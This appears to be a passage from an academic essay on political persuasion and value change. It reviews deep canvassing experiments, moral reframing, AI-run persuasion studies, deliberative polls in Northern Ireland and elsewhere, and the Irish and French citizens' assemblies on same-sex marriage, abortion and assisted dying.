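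The method rests on the idea that people resist persuasion because changing their minds means admitting a mistake. Facts are also easier to argue with than stories. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs.

### The Miami experiment

The first famous study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014 by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, reported that a short conversation could lastingly change opinions on same-sex marriage. Broockman and Kalla found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it, and the journal retracted it in May 2015. LaCour, the first author, admitted falsifying some details, including some about the data collection, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that he disputed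 the accusations but said he could not prove his case because the original data had been destroyed.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then published an experiment of their own, on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. They recruited 1,825 registered voters to what looked like an ordinary university opinion survey, then randomly assigned half to a deep canvassing conversation and half to a placebo conversation about recycling. People who open the door to a stranger may differ from people who don't, so canvassers visited both groups and the researchers compared only the 501 people who came to the door.

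These canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. The researchers surveyed the voters three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later, placing a few questions about transgender people among dozens on other subjects. They looked for signs that anyone had connected the surveys with the visit and found none. A wish to please the organisers is therefore a less likely explanation for these results than for the warmer feelings in Dallas.

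The canvassed group was more accepting of transgender people than the placebo group in all four surveys, and rated them about 10 points higher on a feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

The results for policy were less clear. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and in the first two surveys both groups supported this law equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the third survey onwards, and registered their reasons beforehand. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to 3. Both groups became less supportive after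 watching a real attack advertisement, but the difference was still 0.40, and 0.30 at three months. The last two results are significant only in a one-sided test, which counts effects only in the expected direction.

The experiment did not test for convergence. People who began more supportive than average and people who began less supportive both became more accepting.

### Taking the stories out

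Kalla and Broockman designed their later experiments to find out which part of the conversation mattered. In the immigration experiment, some voters in Tennessee and California had the full conversation and others had the same conversation without the stories. Two more experiments were again about transgender people, one conducted at the door and one by telephone. The table gives average effects on attitudes, in standard deviations, compared with a placebo group. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of the placebo group to about its 53rd percentile.

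| Experiment | Effect on everyone reached | Estimated effect on those who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, with stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, without stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, participants' stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, stories by telephone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

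The arguments and corrections about immigration had no detectable effect without the stories. The full conversation also lasted about twice as long, which could explain some of the difference, but longer conversations were no more effective than shorter ones in the second experiment.

The effects were real but small, and the doorstep replications about transgender people were about half as effective as the Miami conversations. Kalla and Broockman had expected the weaker results because the new canvassing organisations had less experience. On average, the share of the survey's immigration policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent, while the share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points. Part of the increase in strong support therefore came from mild supporters becoming strong ones, which can widen the distance between them and their opponents.

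Later work suggests that the voter's own story matters less than the name "exchange" implies. In the second experiment, a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet worked about as well alone as with the participants' stories. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, tested several uses of stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

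Listening does not seem to be essential to persuasion either. In *Listen for a change*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues arranged ten-minute video calls about unauthorized immigration between trained canvassers and 1,485 Americans, and varied the stories and the quality of the listening separately. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), good listening increased trust and made people less defensive, but may not have made the canvassers more persuasive.

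Even an AI model, which has no life story to share, can have a similar effect. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Attitudes tended to change most when the AI asked participants about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and it told them a story about a particular immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an automated version of the Miami conversation and found positive effects after statistical adjustment, but so many people dropped out, and so unevenly between the groups, that the true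 effect could be zero.

### How long one conversation lasts

Most of the movement in America in One Room had disappeared ten months later, so it is surprising that a ten-minute conversation on a doorstep had any lasting effect. In the immigration experiment, the effect on policy opinions was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The effect on prejudice was 0.07 in the first two surveys and 0.05 in the last, when it could have been due to chance. *Gay persuasion update* (2016), a statistics blog post, had predicted that persuasion would work less well in live politics because both sides would be trying to persuade. The experiment partly answers that doubt, since the canvassing took place before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants.

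Other campaigns have had less lasting success. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens tested conversations about reducing the use of jail. A community organisation held more than 1,400 of these conversations in mostly white neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County, according to Brock-Petroshius's *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*. Support for the policy was higher a week later, whether or not the canvassers had talked about racism. But the effects held up less well after voters had heard an opposing message, and after six months.

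A lasting effect does not show that values have changed, because changes in ordinary political opinions can last too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political questions with an AI model instructed to persuade them. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later.

### Arguing from the listener's values

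Moral reframing starts from the observation that liberals and conservatives tend to emphasise different values. Voelkel (2017) notes in *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* that conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals rely more on care and fairness. Campaigners usually argue from their own side's values, which may mean little to the people they need to persuade.

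The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer showed in a series of experiments that arguments for a policy can win over its opponents by appealing to their values. A liberal who sees same-sex marriage as a matter of equal treatment could tell conservatives that it strengthens families and holds the nation together. A conservative who wants higher military spending could present the armed forces to liberals as a route to social equality. Most later experiments have also found that moral reframing helps persuade people, and Voelkel extended the technique from policies to candidates.

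Moral reframing deliberately leaves the listener's values in place. In the earlier electric bus example, it gives Ben a reason to support the buses without changing how much he cares about the environment or the cost. A liberal and a conservative might both come to support same-sex marriage, the liberal for the sake of equality and the conservative for the sake of the family. They would then agree on that policy, but they might disagree again if someone proposed making divorce easier.

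Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale*, gave American respondents a questionnaire about their moral values, then had an AI model argue for transgender rights in terms of the values each person rated highest. Support rose by 0.11 to 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect was uncertain several weeks later. In a sample conversation, a man at first refuses to recognise transgender people as such but ends by accepting their choice of toilet. During the conversation, the AI tells him that he values fairness and asks whether transgender people deserve the same respect as everyone else. It is hard to say no to that question, so some of his agreement may have been politeness. Because the control group had no conversation, the experiment cannot show how much the moral tailoring added.

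Recent evidence casts some doubt on the idea that liberals and conservatives start from different values. In three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues measured each participant's most important moral value instead of guessing it from their politics. For most liberals and most conservatives, that value was care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value worked modestly better on several measures. If people on both sides put compassion first, part of their disagreement must come from something else, such as factual beliefs, lower-ranked values, or views about who should receive compassion.

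Moral arguments can also make agreement harder. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that moral arguments about new technologies made people less willing to compromise. A reframed argument might persuade someone to support one policy but make them less willing to compromise on the next.

### A field test on abortion

Abortion is a harder test for both techniques. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) doubted that the Miami result would carry over to abortion, because American opinion on it had been steady for decades while opinion on transgender rights was changing quickly. The people persuaded in Miami may have been about to change their minds anyway. An early study of long canvassing conversations on abortion found no effect on attitudes.

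Kalla, Adam Levine and Broockman then combined the two techniques in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*. In the study, 52 canvassers from Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortion and other health services, spoke to 1,034 voters. Canvassers listened for the values a voter mentioned and worked them into their own stories. According to KFF Health News, Kalla said it made little difference whether canvassers described their own abortion or that of a friend or relative.

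The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, but the researchers report only "some evidence" that opinions on policy changed. Planned Parenthood Action Fund is more confident, saying that its 2018 study with researchers showed increased support for abortion rights. Willingness to act, the stronger result, can rise among people who already agree with the canvasser, without anyone changing their position.

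### Whether deep canvassing changes what people value

A voter who starts to treat an immigrant's hardship as a reason to support a policy, having given it no weight before, now extends his concern to more people. That is closer to a change in values than a new belief about the economy would be. The immigration experiment offers some evidence that canvassing produced this kind of change. Facts and arguments alone had no effect, so the corrections on the canvasser's list cannot explain the result. The largest effect was on a question about compassion, which Kalla and Broockman left out of part of their analysis because it did not describe a specific policy.

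They offer a more modest explanation. They wanted the stories to bring compassion to mind, so that voters would apply to immigration a value they already held, as participants in Manchester may have done with their concern for the innocent. A reminder alone would probably not affect someone's answers four months later, but a lasting habit of connecting compassion with immigrants might.

Stories also teach people how others live, such as why a family left home or what happened to a woman in a restaurant. This new information explains the success of the video and of perspective-getting at least as well as a change in values does. The voter may always have thought that innocent people should not suffer, but may not have known that these people were suffering.

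As with the Manchester answers, it would help to know whether the change carries over to other attitudes, such as voters' views of prisoners or homeless people. The Miami surveys included dozens of questions on other subjects, but Broockman and Kalla report effects only on attitudes towards transgender people and the law protecting them. The evidence so far is consistent with a small widening of concern but does not establish one.

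### Who chooses the direction

All these campaigns had decided which view they wanted voters to adopt before canvassing began. They also chose the topics and stories that worked best. The Assembly describes how Down Home, a campaign group in North Carolina, tried talking to voters about transgender issues and then education before settling on abortion, which got more of a response. Before the immigration experiment, organisers spent about six weeks testing prompts. They rejected a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers thought it produced less understanding of what immigrants go through. When campaigns select their methods this way, a shift in the desired direction shows that people can be persuaded, but not where they would have ended up if they had reflected freely.

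Persuasive AI makes the problem more obvious. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers. If the same system could argue as effectively for the opposite conclusion, people's opinions after talking to it would mostly reflect its instructions.

Defenders of deep canvassing can reply that personal experience provides relevant reasons, whatever the motives of the campaigner who shares it. Someone judging a law on discrimination without knowing what discrimination is like lacks important information, as Fred did when he asked for the wrong box. Idealized reflection requires full information, which presumably includes how a policy affects the people who live under it.

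This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because full information would include everyone's experiences, such as those of a worker who believes he lost his job because of immigration. Idealized reflection also requires sound reasoning, but Kalla and Broockman say that stories persuade partly by putting people in a less critical state of mind. People can also understand someone's experience without coming to agree with them. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* examines how such stories build respect between opponents, and points out that people can respect someone whose moral beliefs they reject.

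The deep canvassing experiments described here all promoted causes associated with the left, so they don't show whether the method works equally well for conservative causes, though Kalla has said that conservative groups can use it too. People do not always move in the direction the canvasser intends. Panagopoulos and Krasno (2026) found that canvassing against campaign finance reform may have increased support for it. But one such result on one issue is not enough to show that people move only towards positions they would endorse on reflection.

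The canvassers may change too. Kalla and Broockman, in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, argue that trying to persuade opponents can make activists less hostile towards them, because the activists hear their opponents' experiences. As in Dallas, though, people can feel warmer towards their opponents without agreeing with them.

A more even-handed technique is to ask people on both sides to make their opponents' case. Hurst and Hurst (2026), in *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States*, had participants write moral arguments against their own position on subjects such as a ban on fracking. This moderated their policy views across four online studies, and in the first two it also increased their understanding of how opponents think. The researchers did not favour one side,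 so the results are better evidence of convergence than a successful canvass. But they concern policy opinions rather than values, and the exercise steered everyone away from their starting view. A study closer to free reflection would give people the best arguments and stories from both sides, then measure whether supporters and opponents had moved closer together.

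## Forums in deeply divided societies

People in Northern Ireland find it harder than Americans do to change their political views and keep the same neighbours, school and church. Catholics and Protestants there tend to marry within their own community and send their children to separate schools. *How Can You Think That?* (2013), a manuscript about a Deliberative Poll in Northern Ireland, cites an estimate that 92.5 per cent of public housing is divided along religious lines.

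Groups with a history of violence may be unable to talk productively. Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (2014) that people may not trust the other side or listen with an open mind, and may dismiss its arguments as a cover for its own interests. Compromise can also be harder. Two parties can settle on a minimum wage between their preferred figures, but it is difficult to find a midpoint between belonging to the United Kingdom and belonging to Ireland.

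Divided communities can reconcile in several ways. Their members may come to like or trust one another more. Their policy opinions may shift towards practical accommodation, such as sharing school buildings. They may also come to agree on the values or identities behind the conflict, such as how much it matters to be British or Irish. A Catholic and a Protestant can trust each other and support sharing school buildings while still wanting their town to belong to different countries.

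### Trust and the contact hypothesis

Fishkin and colleagues explained the warmer feelings between partisans in Dallas with the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. It holds that prejudice falls when groups meet as equals and cooperate. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies in 2006 and found an average correlation of −0.21, meaning people with more contact tended to be somewhat less prejudiced. They saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice". Paluck quotes and re-examines this claim in *Contact hypothesis reevaluated*. Prejudiced people also avoid contact, which could account for part of the correlation. The effects are better established for feelings than for beliefs, and stronger among majorities than minorities.

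The Deliberative Poll in Omagh tested whether a single day of contact could have such an effect. Omagh is a mixed district of nearly 48,000 people. According to Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland*, 565 parents answered a questionnaire about the future of local schools, and 127 of them came to discuss it on 27 January 2007. Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018) gives these figures for how each community saw the other:

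| Opinion of the other community | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants were trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were trustworthy | 47% | 62% |

Participants' liking for each community changed less. The share of all participants with a favourable view of Catholics rose from 54 to 59 per cent, and of Protestants from 54 to 55 per cent. These figures include people's views of their own community, so some change in views of the other community may not show. Still, they suggest that parents gained respect for the other side's reasoning without coming to like that side much more.

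The sample was also small. About 41 of the 121 people who completed the final questionnaire were Protestants, so a rise of 9 percentage points amounts to about four people. Newcastle University says the researchers compared the second poll with the first, which all 565 parents had answered. If the figures in the table come from that comparison, part of the change may reflect who chose to attend.

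A Belgian experiment gives better evidence that the mix of people matters. For *Building bridges across political divides* (2013), Caluwaerts and Deschouwer put Flemish and French speakers into discussion groups, some with one language community and some with both, and varied the rule for reaching a decision. Pow and Garry report in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* (2023) that Caluwaerts found higher-quality deliberation in the mixed groups. People may explain themselves more carefully to someone who doesn't share their assumptions.

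Caluwaerts and Reuchamps (2014), in *Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, used two Belgian experiments to study what improved people's attitudes towards the other language community. The quality of the deliberation had only a limited effect. The most important factor was whether the group included members of the other community. If good arguments had produced the warmer attitudes, the quality of the discussion should have mattered more, so meeting members of the other community seems to have been enough.

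Contact can also fail. Pow and Garry cite a study by Magdalena Wojcieszak in which polarization and prejudice between groups increased after deliberation.

### Support for practical accommodation

The Omagh questionnaire covered several ways for schools to work together, some of which would preserve separate Catholic and Protestant schools.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
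| Schools share facilities | 68% | 79% |
| Schools form partnerships with the closest schools | 60% | 72% |
| Pupils spend time in mixed classes | 79% | 80% |
| More religiously integrated schools | 72% | 69% |
| Schools share a campus | 60% | 56% |
| Schools under joint management | 58% | 53% |

Support grew for cooperation between separate schools. It did not grow for more integrated schools or joint management, although changes of 3 to 5 points among so few people could easily be due to chance. Mixed classes were already so popular that there was little room for support to rise.

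*How Can You Think That?* reports that Catholics and Protestants held similar opinions on these policies to begin with, so this was not convergence between the two communities. They also shared a practical problem, as fewer children were being born and schools of every kind faced pressure to cooperate or merge. The share of parents who thought that changes could benefit children from both communities equally rose from 40 to 51 per cent. That is a factual belief, and it matters in a place where people often assume that one side's gain is the other's loss.

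Participants also became better at explaining views they did not hold. The researchers asked them to list reasons that supporters and opponents of four school policies would give, and on the day they listed over 35 per cent more than a control group. Under balanced enrolment, schools would take a more even mix of pupils, and Protestants and Catholics learned arguments against this policy at about the same rate. A month later participants could list far fewer arguments, though still more than the control group. The researchers found no evidence that learning arguments had caused people to change their opinions on policy, and the manuscript says that people who could see how someone might hold a view usually still disagreed with it.

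The poll may still have had practical consequences. Officials told Newcastle University that the poll had helped prepare the way for a plan to move six secondary schools of different denominations to a shared site at Lisanelly, a former army base. Parents' support for shared campuses fell slightly during the event, but over half were still in favour at the end. The university was describing the impact of its own research, so it had a reason to emphasise the poll's influence.

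Kim, Fishkin and Luskin (2018), in *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*, separated the effect of contact with minority members from the other effects of a Deliberative Poll. They studied 339 non-Aboriginal participants in a 2001 Australian poll on reconciliation and 230 non-Roma participants in a 2007 Bulgarian poll on the Roma. In Australia, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the non-Aboriginal participants to small groups with Aboriginal members. In Bulgaria, they assigned everyone to groups at random, which left 41 people in groups without Roma. Everyone received the same briefing document and could attend the same expert sessions, so the comparison isolates the effect of having a minority member in the group.

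On a scale from 0 to 1, this contact raised Australians' support for an apology and formal acknowledgement of past wrongs by 0.08. It raised Bulgarians' support for government help with housing in Roma ghettos by 0.10. Contact had no clear direct effect on Australians' support for teaching Aboriginal history or for general government assistance. Support for both was already high before the event, at 0.83 and 0.76.

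In Australia, average support for acknowledgement rose by 0.15 across the non-Aboriginal participants, and meeting a minority member explained only part of that rise. In Bulgaria, average support for housing help rose by just 0.04. This implies that people in the groups without Roma members became slightly less supportive, though 41 people are too few to be sure.

Kim and colleagues then used mediation analysis to find out why contact had an effect in Australia. A stronger belief that Aboriginal people were disadvantaged explained the effect, but greater knowledge, measured with three questions about Aboriginal history and law, did not. They conclude that empathetic understanding matters more than factual knowledge about a group.

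But the questions about disadvantage were largely factual too. They asked whether Aboriginal people were better or worse off than other Australians in matters such as health, housing, life expectancy and imprisonment. A participant who learned from another how much younger Aboriginal people tend to die may have supported an apology because of values she already held. The researchers also measured these beliefs at the same time as the final policy opinions, so people who had come to favour an apology for other reasons may have adjusted their beliefs about disadvantage to match.

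The study also does not show whether the majority and the minority converged. Kim and colleagues had too few minority participants (51 Aboriginal and 25 Roma) to analyse their opinions, which may also have changed. They did not test for warmer feelings either. In Bulgaria, the earlier results from Sofia showed that participants became less willing to keep Roma in separate neighbourhoods but more inclined to associate those neighbourhoods with crime, so people can support accommodation while thinking worse of the group in some respects.

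### Discussing the conflict itself

Researchers who study meetings between Jews and Palestinians distinguish encounters that emphasise what the two groups have in common from encounters that deal directly with the conflict and the imbalance of power. The Omagh poll was closer to the first kind. To see what happens when citizens discuss the dispute itself, Pow and Garry compared two forums in Belfast. At the first, in 2018, 75 people spent two weekends discussing social care for older people, an issue that does not divide nationalists, who want a united Ireland, from unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom. At the second, in March 2019, 49 people spent a day discussing Northern Ireland's constitutional status.

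More than nine in ten participants in each forum said that people had treated one another's views with respect. Pow and Garry had expected the constitutional discussion to be less respectful, but agreement was stronger in that forum. They suggest that its participants may have been pleasantly surprised after years of watching politicians argue about the subject.

Fewer people said they had changed their minds, however:

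| Participants who said their views had changed | Social care | Constitutional status |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalists | 70% | 0% |
| Unionists | 40% | 25% |
| Neither | 67% | 25% |

(One sentence in the article attributes the 70 and 67 per cent to the constitutional forum, but each forum's totals fit only the arrangement shown here.) The constitutional forum had only about seven nationalists, so the zero is less striking than it looks. The difference between the forums as a whole is too large to be due to chance, but the forums also differed in length and in how the organisers recruited people.

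In a note, Pow and Garry add that when they compared participants' actual preferences before and after, opinions seem to have changed more often in the constitutional forum, though the comparison is uncertain because the two forums used different scales. People may be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they have changed their minds on a question tied to their identity. They may also have changed their minds about something narrower than unification itself. The day focused on what form a united Ireland might take if majorities on both sides of the border voted for one, and in particular on whether Northern Ireland would keep its own devolved government. A unionist could come to prefer one of these models as the lesser evil and remain just as opposed to unification.

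Steiner, Jaramillo and colleagues, in *Deliberation across Deeply Divided Societies* (2017), analyse discussions between former guerrillas and former paramilitaries in Colombia, between Serbs and Bosniaks in Bosnia, and between police officers and residents of Brazilian favelas. To learn what makes such discussions better or worse from one minute to the next, they looked for "deliberative transformative moments", the points at which a contribution raises or lowers the level of deliberation. The University of Bern's *Deliberation* page offers English translations of the Colombian discussions.

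This method measures how well people talk to each other. A discussion can rise to a high level because a former guerrilla explains why he joined and a former paramilitary listens and gives a considered reply, even if both still believe their own side was right. Steiner and colleagues also examined whether long stretches of deliberation led to good outcomes, but a good outcome need not involve shared values. Pow and Garry cite work by Juan Ugarriza and Enzo Nussio on communities recovering from conflict, which suggests that citizen deliberation has limited potential where trust between groups falls below a basic level.

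### Easier topics and absent opponents

The organisers in Omagh chose schooling, a subject on which the two communities turned out to hold similar opinions. This was reasonable for a first attempt, and parents had a real decision to think about. But success with schooling is weak evidence of how people would respond to questions that divide their communities, such as policing or which flag to fly.

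Some organisers look for common ground on the harder questions by choosing participants who are likely to find it. In *Political visions from the grassroots*, Todd, Deane and McEvoy developed "deliberative cafés" between October 2024 and April 2025. People from both sides of the Irish border met at these cafés to discuss the island's constitutional future. *Translocal Deliberation* describes cafés of this kind for women from four rural constituencies. The organisers chose women because they were likely to share everyday problems and to be open to discussion despite political differences. The organisers hoped participants could agree on criteria for judging constitutional proposals even if they disagreed about the proposals. This would be a form of meta-agreement, which seems a more realistic aim than agreement on nationality.

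As in Dallas, the people who stayed at home may have been the hardest to bring together. In Omagh, 250 of the 565 parents said they were willing to take part, and about half of those came. Catholics made up 68 per cent of the original sample but 63 per cent of those who completed the final questionnaire. The researchers had expected Protestants to be keener to attend, because their share of the population was falling and they had more reason to "fight their corner". Participants did not differ significantly from the others in knowledge, education or sex, but the comparison did not include hostility towards the other community, which would matter most here. In Colombia the participants were former fighters, so the discussions could not show how people still committed to the war would have behaved.

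A forum can also be politically unbalanced even when its religious mix matches the population's. Both Belfast forums had about the right proportions of Catholics and Protestants, but nationalists, about a fifth of the population, made up 48 per cent of the forum on social care and only 14 per cent of the one on the constitution. Pow and Garry recommend that organisers recruit by relevant attitudes as well as by background. They also acknowledge that neither forum had the power to decide anything, and that higher stakes might have made the discussions worse. A unionist might find it much harder to listen politely to the case for a united Ireland if the forum were about to vote on it.

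## Citizens' assemblies on abortion, same-sex marriage and assisted dying

The two Belfast forums had no power to make decisions. In Ireland and France, governments have asked citizens chosen largely by lot to vote on same-sex marriage, abortion and assisted dying, and the law later changed each time. These questions involve values more directly than the future of an airport does. But the organisers wanted recommendations rather than experimental data, and the official reports on same-sex marriage and assisted dying include neither a survey of members' opinions on arrival nor a control group.

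| Forum | Members | Length | Main vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Constitutional Convention, 2013 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians, a chairman | One weekend | 79% for same-sex marriage | 62% of voters approved it in 2015 |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–17 | 99 citizens, a chair | Five weekends | 87% against keeping the constitutional clause on abortion in full | 66% of voters approved its replacement in 2018 |
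| French citizens' convention, 2022–23 | 184 citizens | 27 days | 76% for assisted dying | The National Assembly passed a law by 291 votes to 241 in 2026 |

### Same-sex marriage in Ireland

According to the official report of the Convention on the Constitution (2013), a polling company picked the 66 citizens at random from the electoral register, while balancing the group by sex, age, region and social class. Political parties nominated the other 33 members. On 13 and 14 April 2013, the members considered whether the Irish constitution should provide for same-sex marriage. They heard from lawyers and a family therapist, then from campaigners on each side, and discussed the question at small tables between sessions.

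Supporters argued mainly from equality and freedom of choice. Some opponents said that the purpose of marriage is to produce children, or that the change would redefine it. Others feared for the welfare of children with same-sex parents, which is partly a factual matter. The therapist, Jim Sheehan, told members that the research so far had found no disadvantage for these children, but was too limited for firm conclusions. This evidence might have led a member to reconsider if she opposed the change only because she expected children to suffer, but it did not bear on the belief that marriage is by nature a union of a man and a woman.

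In the ballot, 79 per cent voted for same-sex marriage, 19 per cent voted against and 1 per cent had no opinion. These figures include the politicians. According to a note from the Citizens' Assembly (2017), the Convention's successor, the organisers announced the results only as percentages and later destroyed the ballot papers, so nobody can now separate the citizens' votes from the politicians'. If all 99 members voted and every politician was in favour, about 45 of the 66 citizens (68 per cent) must have been in favour too. The citizens' share was higher if any politicians voted no.

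The yes-or-no question also hid a middle position. The Convention's report mentions members who were uncomfortable with full marriage rights but wanted the law to give same-sex couples more equality and recognition. They discussed a compromise with the legal experts, but no consensus emerged in the time available, and the Convention did not vote on any such proposal. The report does not record how many members held this view or how they voted.

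The referendum took place in May 2015. The official result was 1,201,607 votes in favour and 734,300 against, on a turnout of 61 per cent (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*).

### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. It recognised the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked a new body, the Citizens' Assembly, to reconsider the amendment. This time, none of the members were politicians. The 99 randomly chosen citizens met under a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, between October 2016 and April 2017 (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2017). They heard from experts in medicine, law and ethics, from advocates,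 and from women who described how the abortion laws had affected their lives (Irish Examiner, *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*).

The members voted in several stages at the final weekend. Even the anti-abortion group SPUC reports, in *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, that 87 per cent opposed keeping the Eighth Amendment in full in the first ballot. Members were much more divided over what should replace it. The Journal reports that 57 per cent wanted to leave the matter to parliament, while the rest preferred a new constitutional provision that dealt directly with abortion and could set out the rights of the unborn and of pregnant women.

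They then voted on when abortion should be lawful. Amnesty International (2017), which campaigned for reform, reports a two-thirds majority for abortion on request at least in early pregnancy, and larger majorities for allowing it later in specific circumstances. The Journal reports that 59 per cent wanted no time limit where the foetus has a fatal abnormality.

The majorities varied with the reason for the abortion and the stage of pregnancy, so many members probably gave some weight to both the unborn and women's freedom, rather than valuing only one. Two members could care about the same things and still vote differently because one gave slightly more weight to the foetus at 20 weeks.

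In May 2018, 66 per cent of Irish voters approved an amendment that lets parliament regulate abortion. Since January 2019, the law has allowed abortion on request in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy.

### Assisted dying in France

Assisted dying can mean assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, or euthanasia, in which someone else administers it. In 2022 the French government asked a citizens' convention whether its end-of-life law was adequate. The law allowed doctors to sedate some dying patients continuously until death, but prohibited both assisted suicide and euthanasia.

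According to the final report of the Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie (2025), the organisers rang randomly generated telephone numbers and chose people who reflected the population's diversity on six criteria, such as age, region and education. The criteria did not include opinion on assisted dying. The 184 members met for nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023, and none dropped out.

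They agreed most about ordinary care, with 97 per cent thinking that France should improve its support for dying people and 94 per cent voting to expand palliative care at home. They voted to allow assisted dying by 76 per cent to 23 per cent, with 1 per cent abstaining. When they chose the most suitable form, 40 per cent wanted patients to have a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia, 28 per cent preferred assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception, 10 per cent wanted assisted suicide alone and 3 per cent wanted euthanasia alone.

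The agreement on palliative care did not require shared values. Opponents of assisted dying hoped that better care would make it unnecessary, while supporters saw the two as complementary. Both sides also appealed to solidarity. Supporters saw being with someone at a death they had chosen as an act of solidarity, while opponents thought that leaving people to choose their own death conflicted with the duty to help them. The two sides were using the same word for different ideas, as with "equality" in Ottonelli and Porello's example.

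The law took another three years. The National Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026, according to Echorouk Online's *La France promulgue la loi sur l’aide à mourir*. The Constitutional Council upheld it in August, and President Macron signed it the following week. According to Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron*, patients must be adults with a serious and incurable illness that is advanced or terminal, be in unbearable physical pain, and be capable of an informed choice. They take the drug themselves unless physically unable to, so parliament chose the form that 28 per cent of the convention had preferred, which was not the option with the most support. In August the government still had to issue detailed rules and aimed to apply the law from early 2027, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026).

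### How many members changed their minds

The Irish Convention's report gives only the final ballots, so it doesn't show how far the discussion changed members' views. The 79 per cent vote at the end of the weekend could mean that discussion persuaded half the members, or that 79 per cent arrived in favour and nobody changed their mind.

When the French convention first voted on the main question, on 19 February 2023, 75 per cent of members were for assisted dying and 19 per cent against (*La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*, Le Quotidien du Médecin). By the final vote, support had risen by one percentage point and opposition by four, mostly because fewer people abstained. The members did not converge in the weeks between the two votes, although individuals may have switched in both directions. The first vote followed nearly three months of debate, so any larger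 change must have come earlier.

The members' recollections suggest that some opinions formed during those months. In the French report, the opponents of assisted dying write that many members started without a settled position, and they list what led some of them to say no. Several of their reasons concern facts or predictions. The evidence from other countries had not convinced them, they feared that inequalities in care would grow, and many doctors and nurses had said they would refuse to cause a death. But they also mention the preciousness of life even in its last moments, and the need to think of a person as part of a family and a society.

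This is one of the few cases where deliberators name a value among what influenced them. But they may have held it all along and only then applied it to assisted dying, like the Manchester participants who imagined being wrongly accused. They were also explaining their position to the public, and people doing that tend to give the reasons that sound best.

The convention's format may have discouraged members from changing their views further. In the early sessions, the organisers put members in new random groups each time. Later, members also worked in "opinion groups" with people who shared their position, and wrote out the case for it. Sunstein's account of like-minded groups suggests that this would strengthen existing views. It probably also produced clearer arguments than a mixed group would have written, so the convention may have recorded its disagreements better but lost some chance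 to reduce them.

### Members who lost the vote

The French report sets out seven arguments for assisted dying and five against, then describes eight groups of opinion, from those who only wanted the existing law fully applied to those who would let any adult of sound mind have an assisted death. The opponents write that legalisation belongs to a vision of society they do not share. Nothing in their chapter suggests that they had adopted the majority's values.

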